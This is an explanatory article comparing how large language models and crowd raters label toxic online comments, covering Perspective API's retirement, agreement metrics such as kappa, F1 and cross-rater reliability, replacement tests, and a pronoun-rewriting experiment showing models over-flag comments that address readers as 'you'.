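# How large language models and human annotators differ when labelling toxic online speech

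## What is being compared when a model and people label toxic speech?

Toxic speech is a loose term for the insults, threats, slurs and plain rudeness that people post in online discussions. Researchers who want to know how common it is, or what provokes it, need a label for every comment they study, often millions of them. For a long time, they either paid raters, usually crowd workers on an online job platform, to read each comment and answer a fixed question about it, or ran a classifier, a program trained on raters' earlier answers. More researchers now ask a large language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, the same question and record its answer. To find out whether these answers can replace people's, they have models and people label the same comments and count the disagreements.

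The usual classifier has been Perspective, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It gives a short text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Fifty of them used it to measure online discourse, and another 61 used it to grade the output of language models. Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. In *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area", and says it will not directly help users move to another tool. Language models are replacing Perspective. When a user of the forum software Discourse asked on the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API* whether to switch to a general language model, the answer was yes.

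When researchers change the tool they use to measure toxic speech, the speech itself can appear to have changed. Researchers have already seen this happen with Perspective. Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time without publishing a log of the changes or letting users stay on an earlier version. Hartmann and colleagues recount that when researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%, although the prompts were the same. Moving from Perspective to language models is a much bigger change than retraining, which is why researchers are interested in how a model produces its labels and how closely they match people's.

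### How raters label a comment

Civil Comments is an archive of reader comments, such as "You're lecturing a fence post," from news sites that used a commenting platform of that name. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers label 1.8 million of these comments using the rating guidelines Jigsaw published for Perspective, and 8% were labelled toxic. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) compared the raters' labels with those of several models on the 1.25 million comments that form complete reply threads.

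A rater saw that sentence alone and chose between four options: very toxic, toxic, hard to say and not toxic. The instructions describe a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and somewhat likely to make the reader leave the discussion, and a very toxic one as hateful or aggressive and very likely to do so. Without any comment it might have been answering, the fence post remark could be a jab at the person addressed or sympathy for someone stuck in an argument with a stubborn third party.

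Several raters labelled each comment. Two thirds of the comments in Yue's threads have exactly four raters, and others have more. Yue infers from the pattern of votes that comments on which the first raters disagreed tended to receive extra raters. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments* gives a usual range of three to ten raters per comment, with thousands for a few. The dataset stores the share of each comment's raters who chose toxic or very toxic. If that share is at least one half, the comment counts as toxic. The result is the reference label, which papers often call the gold label.

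With four raters, a two-two tie is enough to label a comment toxic, so the rule does not require a strict majority. "Hard to say" has the same effect as "not toxic", since only the top two options add to the share. A comment with one toxic vote and three "hard to say" votes therefore gets the same label as a comment with one toxic vote and three "not toxic" votes. No rater called the fence post toxic, so its share was zero and its reference label is non-toxic.

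A comment might have received a different label from other people or if the question had been asked differently. The first training record on the dataset card, *Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, is a comment that begins "This is so cool" and ends by congratulating someone on a great idea. None of its four raters found it toxic, but the record shows that the commenting platform had rejected it. Five new raters judged 9,903 of the archive's replies with the preceding comment in view, and by their votes 1.2% were toxic, compared with 7.2% by the votes of the original raters, who saw the replies alone. Some of that drop may come from the change of raters, but it is large enough that showing comments alone is hard to treat as a neutral choice.

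### How a model labels the same comment

Yue put the raters' question to Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's models, keeping its form as close to the original as a text prompt allows. In a standing instruction, Yue told the model to act as a careful content moderator who rates comments posted under news articles. The message lists the four options, lettered A to D, with the raters' definitions, followed by the comment in quotation marks and a request for a single letter. Yue capped the answer at five tokens (word fragments) and turned off the model's option to reason at length first. A short script finds the first standalone capital letter from A to D in the answer. Only A or B counts as a flag, meaning the label "toxic", so "hard to say" is again treated as non-toxic.

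Haiku's answer for the fence post fell on the toxic side. That single answer decides the model's label, whereas the human label depended on half the raters choosing toxic. The question also asks whether a comment would make "you" leave a discussion. A rater can answer from his or her own reaction, but Haiku isn't taking part in a discussion, so it can at best estimate how people would react.

Instead of reading off the letter a model chooses, a researcher can label comments using the probabilities behind the letters if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. Yue did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the probabilities of A and B and counting a comment as toxic if the sum reached a cut-off. With the same model, prompt and news comments, 57% of the comments counted as toxic at a cut-off of one half, the obvious choice, and 7.5% at a higher cut-off chosen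 to match the share that the raters labelled toxic. Perspective's users also had to choose a threshold to turn its scores, which range from 0 to 1, into labels, and according to Hartmann and colleagues they often didn't report it.

Some researchers design matching labelling tasks for people and models. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) wanted to find hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. In a pilot with one broad question, their raters agreed little better than chance, so the researchers split the question in two. Raters then decided whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and, if so, whether it portrayed these groups negatively, for instance through stereotypes or talk of deportation. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received the same questions and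 guidelines, and returned its answers in a fixed, machine-readable format. This design lets researchers trace a disagreement to one of the questions, and the raters disagreed with one another far more on the second than on the first.

### What the votes leave out

A yes-or-no reference label summarises annotators' votes, which are often split. About a quarter of the Civil Comments posts labelled non-toxic had at least one vote for toxicity or for a subtype such as insult. People disagree more about hate speech. Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021) describes a study in which people labelled tweets containing words from a hate speech lexicon. A majority of raters saw hate speech in 5% of the tweets, and all the raters saw it in only 1.3%.

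People also contradict themselves. The same person may accept a comment one day and object to a nearly identical one later, through inattention, a misread question or real ambivalence. A plain count of votes mixes this inconsistency with lasting disagreement between people who would each give the same answer every time. A Stanford team led by the computer scientist Mitchell Gordon tried to separate the two by using how consistently each rater treated similar language to estimate the answer that rater would settle on. The team then tested existing classifiers against those steadier answers. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, toxicity classifiers that had scored 0.95 against the ordinary labels scored at most 0.73. Removing the inconsistency still left a great deal of sincere disagreement, which the ordinary reference label had hidden.

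Models also label the same comment differently at different times, though less often than people do. When Yue had Haiku relabel about 60,000 comments in a later batch, 2.4% of the labels changed. This consistency is not evidence that the labels are right, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

The majority label still has value. Hakimi and colleagues asked an independent expert to relabel 120 of their TikTok comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the crowd had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual crowd workers more than the workers agreed with one another, which supports pooling their votes. But the pooled label doesn't distinguish a comment that everyone condemned from one that barely met the threshold. Some researchers therefore keep the share of toxic votes, called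 a soft label, which is 0.5 for a tie and 1 when everyone votes toxic.

### The two-by-two table

Once each comment has a label from the model and a reference label from the raters, it falls into one of four cells. For Haiku on Yue's news comments, scaled to a round thousand, the counts are these:

| | Reference label: toxic | Reference label: non-toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Haiku: toxic** | 49 | 174 | 223 |
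| **Haiku: non-toxic** | 27 | 750 | 777 |
| **Total** | 76 | 924 | 1,000 |

The fence post comment is one of the 174 that the model labels toxic but the reference label does not. These are cases of over-flagging. The false-positive rate is the share of the reference label's non-toxic comments that the model flags, here 174 of 924, or 18.8%. The 27 comments in the lower left are cases of under-flagging, which the model did not flag although the raters' votes made them toxic. The false-negative rate is the share of toxic comments that the model misses, here 27 of 76, or about 35%.

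The flag rate is the share of all comments that a labeller calls toxic. Haiku's is 22.3%. Based on the raters' votes, the prevalence of toxicity, or its share of the corpus, is 7.6%. A study that relied only on Haiku's labels would report a prevalence almost three times as high.

Individual raters also make errors by this measure. To estimate how often, Yue drew one rater per comment at random and compared that rater's vote with the majority vote of the comment's other raters. The single raters over-flagged 6.5% of the non-toxic comments and under-flagged about 40% of the toxic ones. Haiku misses slightly fewer toxic comments than a single rater does, but it over-flags non-toxic comments at nearly three times the human rate.

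A model and human raters can flag the same share of comments but disagree about which ones are toxic. Yue also had Haiku rate comments from 0 to 100 and flagged the highest-rated ones, as many as the raters had called toxic. This made the two flag rates equal, but the flagged comments included only 37% of those the raters had called toxic. The rest were missed, and an equal number of comments that the raters had not called toxic were flagged instead.

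### Toxicity and its neighbours

Toxicity is only one of the concepts a dataset may label. Researchers call such a concept, as the dataset's instructions define it, a construct. Hate speech attacks people over a protected characteristic such as race, religion or sexuality. A personal attack insults, belittles or threatens a particular person for any reason. Offensive language is broader and usually includes swearing that isn't aimed at anyone. "You are an idiot" is toxic and a personal attack, but it is not hate speech. "People of that faith should not be allowed to vote" is hate speech, even though it is politely worded and doesn't single out an individual. Two datasets can cover the same site but label different constructs. For *Wikipedia Talk Labels: Toxicity*, raters judged whether discussion comments were toxic or healthy contributions, while for *Wikipedia Talk Labels: Personal Attacks*,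 raters looked for personal attacks.

If a researcher asks a model whether comments are toxic and scores its answers against hate-speech labels, every rude comment that doesn't target a protected group will look like over-flagging, even where the model correctly called it toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in work with Perspective, where some researchers asked about hate speech or political incivility but measured toxicity without mentioning the difference. They also object that Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as both rude and likely to drive people away, while its rating scheme, as they read it, requires only one of the two. The answer options that Yue reproduces do combine the two conditions, so it is unclear how far the looser reading affected the votes on Civil Comments.

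Datasets differ as much in how common the positive class is, meaning the comments that carry the label of interest. Yue compared models with raters on five corpora besides Civil Comments:

| Corpus | Construct | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments, news sites | toxicity | 7.6% |
| Wikipedia talk pages | personal attack | 10.9% |
| Reddit threads | abuse | 16.2% |
| Reddit conversations | hate speech | 23.6% |
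| Chats between people and chatbots | unsafe message | 39.2% |
| Gab conversations | hate speech | 43.3% |

These shares are a poor measure of how unpleasant each site is, because the researchers who compiled the two hate-speech corpora searched for conversations by hateful keywords, and half of the Wikipedia conversations were included because they end in a personal attack. But the share of positives strongly affects how often a flag matches the raters' label. Haiku flags 223 of every thousand news comments, and 174 of those (78%) are non-toxic by the raters' votes. If Haiku had the same two error rates on a corpus with Gab's share of positives, only about 27% of its flags would be on non-toxic comments.

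## How is the gap between model and human labels measured?

Researchers rarely report the whole two-by-two table. They summarise its four counts in one or two numbers, each of which leaves out some information, so the same model can look excellent by one measure and unusable by another.

### Flag rates and error rates

The crudest measure is the flag-rate ratio:

flag-rate ratio = model's flag rate ÷ raters' flag rate

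For Haiku on the Civil Comments threads, the ratio is 22.3 ÷ 7.6, or 2.9. Researchers can calculate it without matching the two sets of labels comment by comment, so a ratio of 1 shows only that the totals match, not that the model and the raters flagged the same comments.

The false-positive rate (FPR) and the false-negative rate (FNR) require matched labels. The FPR is the share of non-toxic comments that a model labels toxic, and the FNR is the share of toxic comments that it misses, so neither depends directly on how common toxicity is. Haiku's FPR is 0.188 and its FNR is 0.349, which makes its true-positive rate (1 − FNR), the share of toxic comments it catches, 0.651. Researchers can apply these rates to another corpus only as a rough guide, because a corpus full of borderline remarks gives any labeller more chances to err.

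The number of false positives and false negatives depends on how common toxic comments are, as well as on the error rates. Non-toxic news comments outnumber toxic ones by about twelve to one, so a false-positive rate of 18.8% produces 174 errors per thousand comments, while a false-negative rate of 35% produces 27. Both rates are also averages over the whole corpus, so they don't show whether the errors are concentrated in one kind of comment.

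### From error rates to prevalence

The prevalence that a study would report from a model's labels follows from these two rates. Let p be the prevalence by the reference labels. The model flags a share 1 − FNR of the toxic comments. It also flags a share FPR of the rest, which make up 1 − p of the corpus. Adding the two gives:

estimated prevalence = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

For Haiku this is 0.076 × 0.651 + 0.924 × 0.188 = 0.049 + 0.174, which gives the 22.3% given earlier. More than three quarters of that figure comes from over-flagged comments. If Haiku kept the same error rates on a corpus with no toxic comments, its labels would still give a prevalence of 18.8%.

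Misses lower the estimate and false alarms raise it, so the two can cancel. That happens when p × FNR equals (1 − p) × FPR. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, came across a nearly perfect case while auditing three models on TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets. The hate-speech part of the audit used 500 tweets, 43.0% of them hateful by the reference labels. These are the results with the plainest of the audit's four prompts:

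| Model | False-negative rate | False-positive rate | Estimated prevalence | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 0.316 | 0.239 | 43.0% | 0.722 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.051 | 0.604 | 75.2% | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.065 | 0.533 | 70.6% | 0.662 |

Zephyr's estimate of the share of hateful tweets is exactly right, although it mislabelled 136 tweets, more than a quarter of the sample. It missed 68 of the 215 hateful tweets but also flagged 68 of the 285 others, so it still flagged 215 in total. The formula gives 0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239 = 0.430. Mistral missed very little hate speech but flagged most of the harmless tweets, so its estimate is too high, at 0.43 × 0.949 + 0.57 × 0.604 = 0.752.

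Zephyr's errors cancel only because the sample happened to be 43% hateful. With the same error rates, it would label 28% of a corpus as hateful if 10% of it were hateful, and 55% if 70% were. A researcher comparing those two corpora would find a difference of 27 percentage points instead of the 60 in the reference labels.

All three are small open models with about seven billion parameters, and Kotte warns that larger or commercial models may make quite different errors. The sample is also small. It has 215 hateful tweets, so chance alone makes Zephyr's false-negative rate uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

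A model's error rates also vary with the type of abuse. When Kotte had the same models label offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets and flagged 3.1% of the others. Mistral, which had labelled far too many tweets as hate speech, missed 31.2% of the offensive tweets and flagged 16.5% of the others.

### Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare labels comment by comment is to count how often they match. Haiku and the raters give the same label to 80% of news comments. That sounds respectable until one considers a program that never flags anything, which would match the raters on 92.4% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each of them flags:

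kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For Haiku, the observed agreement is the share of comments that both sides call toxic plus the share that both call non-toxic:

0.076 × 0.651 + 0.924 × 0.812 = 0.800

The chance agreement is what would result if Haiku handed out its flags at random. Both sides would then flag 0.223 × 0.076 of the comments, or 0.017, and both would leave alone 0.777 × 0.924, or 0.718. Together that makes 0.735, so:

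kappa = (0.800 − 0.735) ÷ (1 − 0.735) = 0.065 ÷ 0.265 ≈ 0.25

The program that never flags also has a chance agreement of 92.4%, so its kappa is zero. Correcting for chance matters whenever one answer dominates. *MultiSoc-4D* (Pramanik, Antu and colleagues, 2026) found that four commercial models had high raw agreement when labelling Bengali comments for sarcasm. Their Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two labellers) was only about −0.001, because the models mostly defaulted to "no".

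Kappa stays the same if the model and the raters swap places, so a value of 0.25 does not show whether the model flags too much or too little. Kappa also depends on prevalence. If Haiku had the same two error rates on a corpus where 43.3% of comments were toxic, the share that is hateful in the Gab corpus, its kappa would nearly double to 0.47, although the model would be no better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. This makes it hard to compare kappas from corpora with different prevalence, even with verbal scales that call one range "fair" and the next "moderate". A study's findings can still be wrong when kappa is high, since the remaining errors may fall exactly where the study makes its comparison.

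### Macro-F1

Papers on automatic classification often report F1 scores instead. The F1 of a label relates the comments on which both sides used it to all the times either side did:

F1 = 2 × comments given the label by both ÷ (comments given it by the model + comments given it by the raters)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of every label's F1 score, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Haiku's F1 for "toxic" is 2 × 49 ÷ (223 + 76), or 0.33. Its F1 for "non-toxic" is 2 × 750 ÷ (777 + 924), or 0.88. The macro-F1 is 0.60, which hides how badly the model does on "toxic", the label the study is about.

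Macro-F1 also doesn't show whether a model mostly misses toxic posts or mostly flags harmless ones. In the TweetEval audit, Zephyr scored 0.631 on offensive language and Mistral 0.622 on hate speech, but Zephyr missed nearly three quarters of the offensive tweets, while Mistral flagged 60% of the tweets that weren't hateful.

Some researchers report F1 for the harmful label alone, which can be even more misleading because it ignores the comments that neither the model nor the human annotators flagged. I calculate from the audit's error rates that Mistral would score 0.69 and Zephyr 0.68, even though Mistral nearly doubled the prevalence of the harmful label.

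### Distances between distributions, and soft labels

When raters can choose between several answers, a researcher may want to compare how the answers are spread overall. Jensen–Shannon divergence is a common choice. If P is the distribution of the raters' answers, Q that of the model's and M the average of the two, then, summing over the answer options:

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P ÷ M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q ÷ M)

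The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For the yes-or-no labels on news comments, the divergence between Haiku and the raters is only 0.03, even though Haiku labels three times as many comments toxic as the raters do. On the hate-speech tweets, it is 0.08 for Mistral and 0 for Zephyr. Like the flag-rate ratio, a divergence taken over a whole corpus compares totals, so it can be 0 even when the model and the raters disagree on individual posts.

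Opposite errors no longer cancel if the researcher compares the distributions for each comment separately and then takes the average. This requires soft labels, and preferably a probability from the model instead of a bare yes or no. Jensen–Shannon divergence works here too, but squared error is easier to follow:

squared error = average over comments of (model's probability − share of toxic votes)²

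Suppose one of four raters called a comment toxic, so its soft label is 0.25. A model that labels it "toxic" with certainty has an error of 0.56, and one that labels it "non-toxic" with certainty has an error of 0.06. If the raters had split two to two, either answer would have an error of 0.25. The yes-or-no reference label for a tie is "toxic", so ordinary scoring would count "non-toxic" as completely wrong.

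The choice between hard and soft scoring changes which labeller counts as ideal, as Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) prove for the test they propose in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. A labeller scored on matching individual raters' answers does best by always giving the majority answer, while one scored by squared error does best by giving the average of the votes. A model that reproduces every majority label can therefore do poorly against soft labels.

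Soft labels are also flawed, because a handful of votes gives only a rough estimate of what people in general think. If exactly half of all potential raters would call a comment toxic, four raters drawn at random will split evenly only three times in eight. A model that predicted the true share would be marked wrong the other five times. Since most comments on a news site attract few toxic votes or none, a model that always predicted zero would have a low average error.

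### The single rater as a yardstick

None of these scores has an obvious passing mark. A kappa of 0.25 is far from 1, but no human rater reaches 1 either. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that the highest score one can reasonably expect depends on the task, and that without knowing that maximum, a researcher can't tell a good score from a poor one.

A model's score is easier to interpret alongside a person's score on the same task. Yue compared single raters with the majority of the other raters and found a kappa of 0.43. On the same news comments, the models' kappas ranged from 0.10 to 0.33 across all the settings tested. The models did worse than one ordinary crowd worker, but the gap is smaller than their raw scores suggest, because the human score is also far below a perfect 1.

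The majority that a rater is compared with should exclude that rater's own vote. With four raters, one vote can decide whether a comment reaches the threshold of one half, so comparing a rater with the full panel would partly measure the rater's agreement with their own vote.

Comparing the model with the majority label is still necessary, because a majority of several people averages out individual mistakes. A model that did as well as one rater could reasonably replace one member of a panel of four, but using it in place of the whole panel would still produce noisier labels.

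### Comparing at equal flag rates

Some labellers disagree only because one is stricter than the other. Two people might rank a thousand comments in the same order from least to most toxic, but one flags the worst 76 and the other the worst 223. Their kappa would be 0.45, the highest value possible with those flag rates. Haiku and the raters flag comments at the same two rates, so part of the gap between Haiku's kappa of 0.25 and a perfect score must come from a difference in strictness.

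To find out how much, a researcher can equalise the flag rates, as Yue did by flagging only Haiku's highest-rated comments. If strictness were the whole problem, the disagreement would vanish. The results for seven models come from a 5% sample of the news articles, about 60,000 comments:

| Model | Share flagged | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, own labels | 22.3% | 0.24 |
| Haiku, highest ratings | 7.5% | 0.31 |
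| Sonnet 5.5, own labels | 27.1% | 0.23 |
| Sonnet 5.5, highest ratings | 7.5% | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 0.30 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.5% | 0.26 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 7.5% | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 0.21 |

Haiku and Sonnet, a larger Anthropic model, agree with the raters somewhat better when they flag fewer comments, but they remain far from full agreement. Most of the gap therefore comes from which comments they flag rather than how many. The comparison is imperfect because the question changed along with the flag rate. For the ratings, Yue used Perspective's definition of toxicity in place of the raters' four options.

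Equal flag rates also make kappa easier to interpret. Every over-flagged comment then has a missed one to match it, and the formula shrinks to:

kappa = (true-positive rate − p) ÷ (1 − p)

The 37% of toxic comments that Haiku's highest ratings caught thus give a kappa of about 0.3.

Researchers can also adjust the human labels to match a model's strictness. Yue flagged the comments with the largest shares of toxic votes until the total matched the number a given model had flagged. This approximates how the raters would have labelled the corpus if they had been as strict as the model, so any remaining difference must be caused by something other than strictness.

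### Cross-rater reliability

Kappa against a majority label treats every departure from it as an error, even on comments where people themselves are divided. Cross-rater reliability, or xRR, instead treats the raters and the models as two panels that have labelled the same comments, and asks how closely one panel reproduces the other. It begins with a cross-kappa, for which each pair of labellers has one member from either panel:

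cross-kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement between the panels ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

If the members of a panel can't agree among themselves, they can hardly agree with outsiders. The normalised version makes allowance for that:

normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa ÷ √(kappa within panel A × kappa within panel B)

Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) applied this to hate speech in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* They used three datasets in which exactly three people had judged each post: DETESTS, in Spanish, and HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech, both in English. Their panel of models was Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1. The models had to answer "True" or "False" and received no definition of hate speech.

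| | DETESTS | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater against the other two, average kappa | 0.84 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Nemo against the raters' majority | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 against the raters' majority | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek against the raters' majority | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Normalised cross-kappa, models and raters | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Two of the three models agree very poorly with human annotators when measured by ordinary kappa. Scores are much higher on normalised cross-kappa, and Piot and colleagues conclude that the models partly capture human labelling patterns but are still less reliable than humans.

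Normalising makes the model and human labels look more similar, largely because of the denominator. The models agreed poorly with one another, with an average kappa between 0.17 and 0.24, and dividing by a small number makes the result larger. The formula implies that the cross-kappa before normalising was only about 0.12 to 0.15. The normalised measure estimates how similar the two panels would look if one could average away each panel's internal noise, but a study that takes its labels from a single model still has all of that noise.

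Piot and colleagues then tried the models' labels on a less demanding task, ranking classifiers. They simulated the classifiers by randomly flipping a growing share of the raters' majority labels, so the classifier with the fewest flips was the best by construction. They scored each classifier against the raters' labels and against a model's labels, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones.

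Nemo's labels ranked the classifiers in almost the same order as the human labels did, with a tau of about 0.95 or more on all three datasets. More surprisingly, Llama 3.1's labels reached a tau of between 0.79 and 0.93, although its kappa with the raters never rose above 0.05. So a model whose individual labels are poor can still rank classifiers much as people do. But Llama 3.1's labels did not show how good the classifiers were, since they gave F1 scores about 0.35 lower on average than the raters' labels did.

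DeepSeek's results show where this fails. Its tau was 0.89 on DETESTS but 0.42 on HateXplain, where its kappa was barely above zero. On Measuring Hate Speech, its kappa was slightly negative and its tau was −0.75, meaning its ranking was largely reversed.

Random flips also make the test easy. They lower each classifier's agreement with the raters without favouring any kind of error, so over thousands of posts the decline will show up even against labels only weakly related to the raters'. Real classifiers make systematic errors, and the simulation doesn't include any classifier that shares a model's errors. Such a classifier would score too high against that model's labels.

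### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

The measures so far leave the researcher to decide what is good enough. Calderon and colleagues designed the alternative annotator test to give a yes or no. It requires a sample of comments that at least three people have labelled, and it runs as follows:

1. Set one rater aside. For each comment, work out what share of the remaining raters gave the same label as the model, and what share gave the same label as the absent rater.
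2. Count how often the model does at least as well as the absent rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's proportion is significantly higher than the rater's minus an allowance, which reflects how much cheaper the model is. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd workers and 0.2 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

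The average of the model's proportions from step 2 also estimates the probability that the model's label is as good as or better than a randomly chosen rater's. In experiments by Calderon and colleagues, at least one of six models passed on nine of ten datasets with some prompt, but none of the datasets was about toxic speech. They found that 50 to 100 comments are often enough, or 100 to 150 with the smaller allowance.

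This test is awkward to use on toxic speech because toxic comments are rare. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that when one answer dominates, a model that always gives that answer can pass through ties alone. Yue's figures for single raters suggest this would happen on news comments. A program that labelled every comment non-toxic would differ from a typical rater on only about one comment in ten, and on slightly more than half of those, the other raters would agree with the program.

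The proposed solution is to weight each comment by how rare its majority label is, so that the toxic and non-toxic groups count equally. The program would then fail badly, but a random sample of 100 news comments contains only about eight toxic ones, so the result would depend heavily on those eight. For hate speech, Calderon and colleagues also suggest giving extra weight to comments that only one rater flags, since that rater may belong to the group under attack.

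Another obstacle is that the test requires the same people to label every comment in the sample, which crowd workers rarely do. AltRA-Test, published by Omar and colleagues in November 2026, removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of comments with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and measures agreement within the panel before and after. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The model passes if the swap raises disagreement by less than a tenth in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.50, the mixed panel's must stay above 0.45.

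The margin grows with human disagreement, so the test becomes too easy to pass when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but it passed in most runs when agreement was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. Yes-or-no labels also need larger samples. With 200 items, 82% of the simulated models that were better than the raters passed, compared with 98% or more when there were at least four possible labels. Neither test can detect mistakes that a model shares with the raters, because both use human agreement as the standard.

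Omar and colleagues ran AltRA-Test on 20 datasets, two of which concern abusive language. On ConvAbuse, which collects abuse in conversations with chatbots, the human panel's agreement was 0.72. Swapping in labels from Gemini-3.1 Pro raised it to 0.73, while labels from the small Gemma-3-4B lowered it to 0.41. On Measuring Hate Speech, no model passed the test.

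## What do models flag that people do not?

Current models flag about three times as many news comments as people do. Claude Haiku 5.5 flags 22% and Sonnet 5.5 flags 27%, while the raters in Yue's data flagged 7.6%. Haiku flags 18.8% of the non-toxic comments, and Sonnet flags 23.2%.

*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) found much less over-flagging. Two raters checked a model's labels for 5,000 conversations on GitHub, a site where programmers work on shared code. They judged only seven (3.5%) of the 200 conversations the model had flagged to be non-toxic, compared with 78% of Haiku's flags on the news comments. Three of the seven contained dismissed suggestions, two contained impatience over an unfixed bug, and the others contained spam and name-calling. The comparison is loose because the GitHub model labelled whole conversations on a different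 kind of site, but it suggests that the amount of over-flagging depends heavily on the material and the task.

On news sites, many of the over-flagged comments have something in common: they address someone as "you".

### Comments that contain "you"

Yue counted the second-person words in every comment, meaning "you", "your", "yours", "yourself", "yourselves" and contractions such as "you're". The count includes general uses, as in "you never know", but leaves out informal spellings such as "u" and "y'all". This is how often each labeller flags non-toxic comments with none of these words and with at least four:

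| Labeller | No second-person word | Four or more | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 12.1% | 50.9% | 4.2 |
| Sonnet | 16.5% | 51.5% | 3.1 |
| Detoxify | 2.6% | 8.4% | 3.2 |
| Single rater | 5.9% | 10.0% | 1.7 |

Yue used Detoxify, a freely available toxicity classifier, as a stand-in for Perspective and set its threshold to flag as many comments as the raters did. Comments with many second-person words may be slightly ruder on average, since single raters also flag them more often. But the rate rises by only four percentage points for a single rater, compared with 39 for Haiku.

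Yue sorted the comments into five bands by length, because a long comment has more room for both "you" and an insult, and found the same rise within each band. The rise also appears among comments that no rater marked as toxic or as a subtype such as insult. Haiku flags 8.3% of these comments if they contain no second-person word and 42.9% if they contain four or more. The pattern is therefore not confined to comments that divided the raters, though the raters may have missed real rudeness in some of the comments they left unmarked.

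About 40% of the non-toxic comments contain a second-person word such as "you", and Yue's figures imply that these make up about 60% of the comments that Haiku over-flags. Haiku flags non-toxic comments without a second-person word about twice as often as a single rater does, so something else must also be causing it to over-flag.

### Rewriting the pronouns

Someone who writes "you" is often also asking a pointed question or contradicting another reader, so the counts alone can't show whether the word itself leads to a flag. To find out, Yue changed only the pronouns in each comment, using a fixed rule to replace "you" with "they" or "them", "your" with "their", and "you people" with "those people". The models labelled the originals and the edited versions together in shuffled order, so a change in a model's behaviour between runs could not be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

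Haiku labels the reply "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaces "you". The same edit removes the toxic label from "Dude, are you stalking him? Kinda creepy," which no rater called toxic.

The main test used about 3,000 comments that fewer than a fifth of their raters had called toxic. Half of them opened a thread, and the other half were replies at least two levels down. A smaller group consisted of comments that were toxic by the raters' votes. For the reverse test, Yue took comments that contained "they" but no "you" and changed "they" to "you". The models' flag rates before and after each change were:

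| Comments and change | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic replies, "you" to "they" | 28.4% → 19.5% | 33.6% → 21.9% |
| Non-toxic opening comments, "you" to "they" | 22.7% → 19.9% | 21.9% → 18.1% |
| Toxic comments, "you" to "they" | 74.0% → 65.1% | 78.8% → 70.2% |
| Non-toxic replies, "they" to "you" | 9.8% → 14.6% | 13.8% → 20.1% |
| Non-toxic opening comments, "they" to "you" | 17.0% → 22.1% | 17.6% → 23.6% |

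Removing "you" from the non-toxic replies eliminates almost a third of Haiku's flags and more than a third of Sonnet's. Adding "you" to comments without it raises both models' flag rates by about five or six percentage points. The pronoun therefore causes some of the over-flagging, rather than only appearing in comments that models flag for other reasons.

The fixed rule sometimes produces bad grammar, such as "I bet them're wrong", and odd wording alone might change a label. The reverse test partly answers this objection, because equally mechanical edits raised the flag rate there. Yue also had Sonnet paraphrase each comment twice, once keeping "you" and once using the third person, with instructions to preserve its meaning, tone and politeness. Haiku flagged 26.7% of the paraphrased replies with "you" and 18.1% of those without it, almost the same drop as with the fixed rule.

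A harder objection is that the edit changes what the writer is doing. Some people might find it ruder to accuse someone of stalking directly than to make the accusation to others. Raters didn't judge the edited comments, so the experiment can't show how much people's votes would have changed. But flags from single raters rose only slightly as the number of second-person words increased, which suggests that people's votes would have changed much less than the models' labels did.

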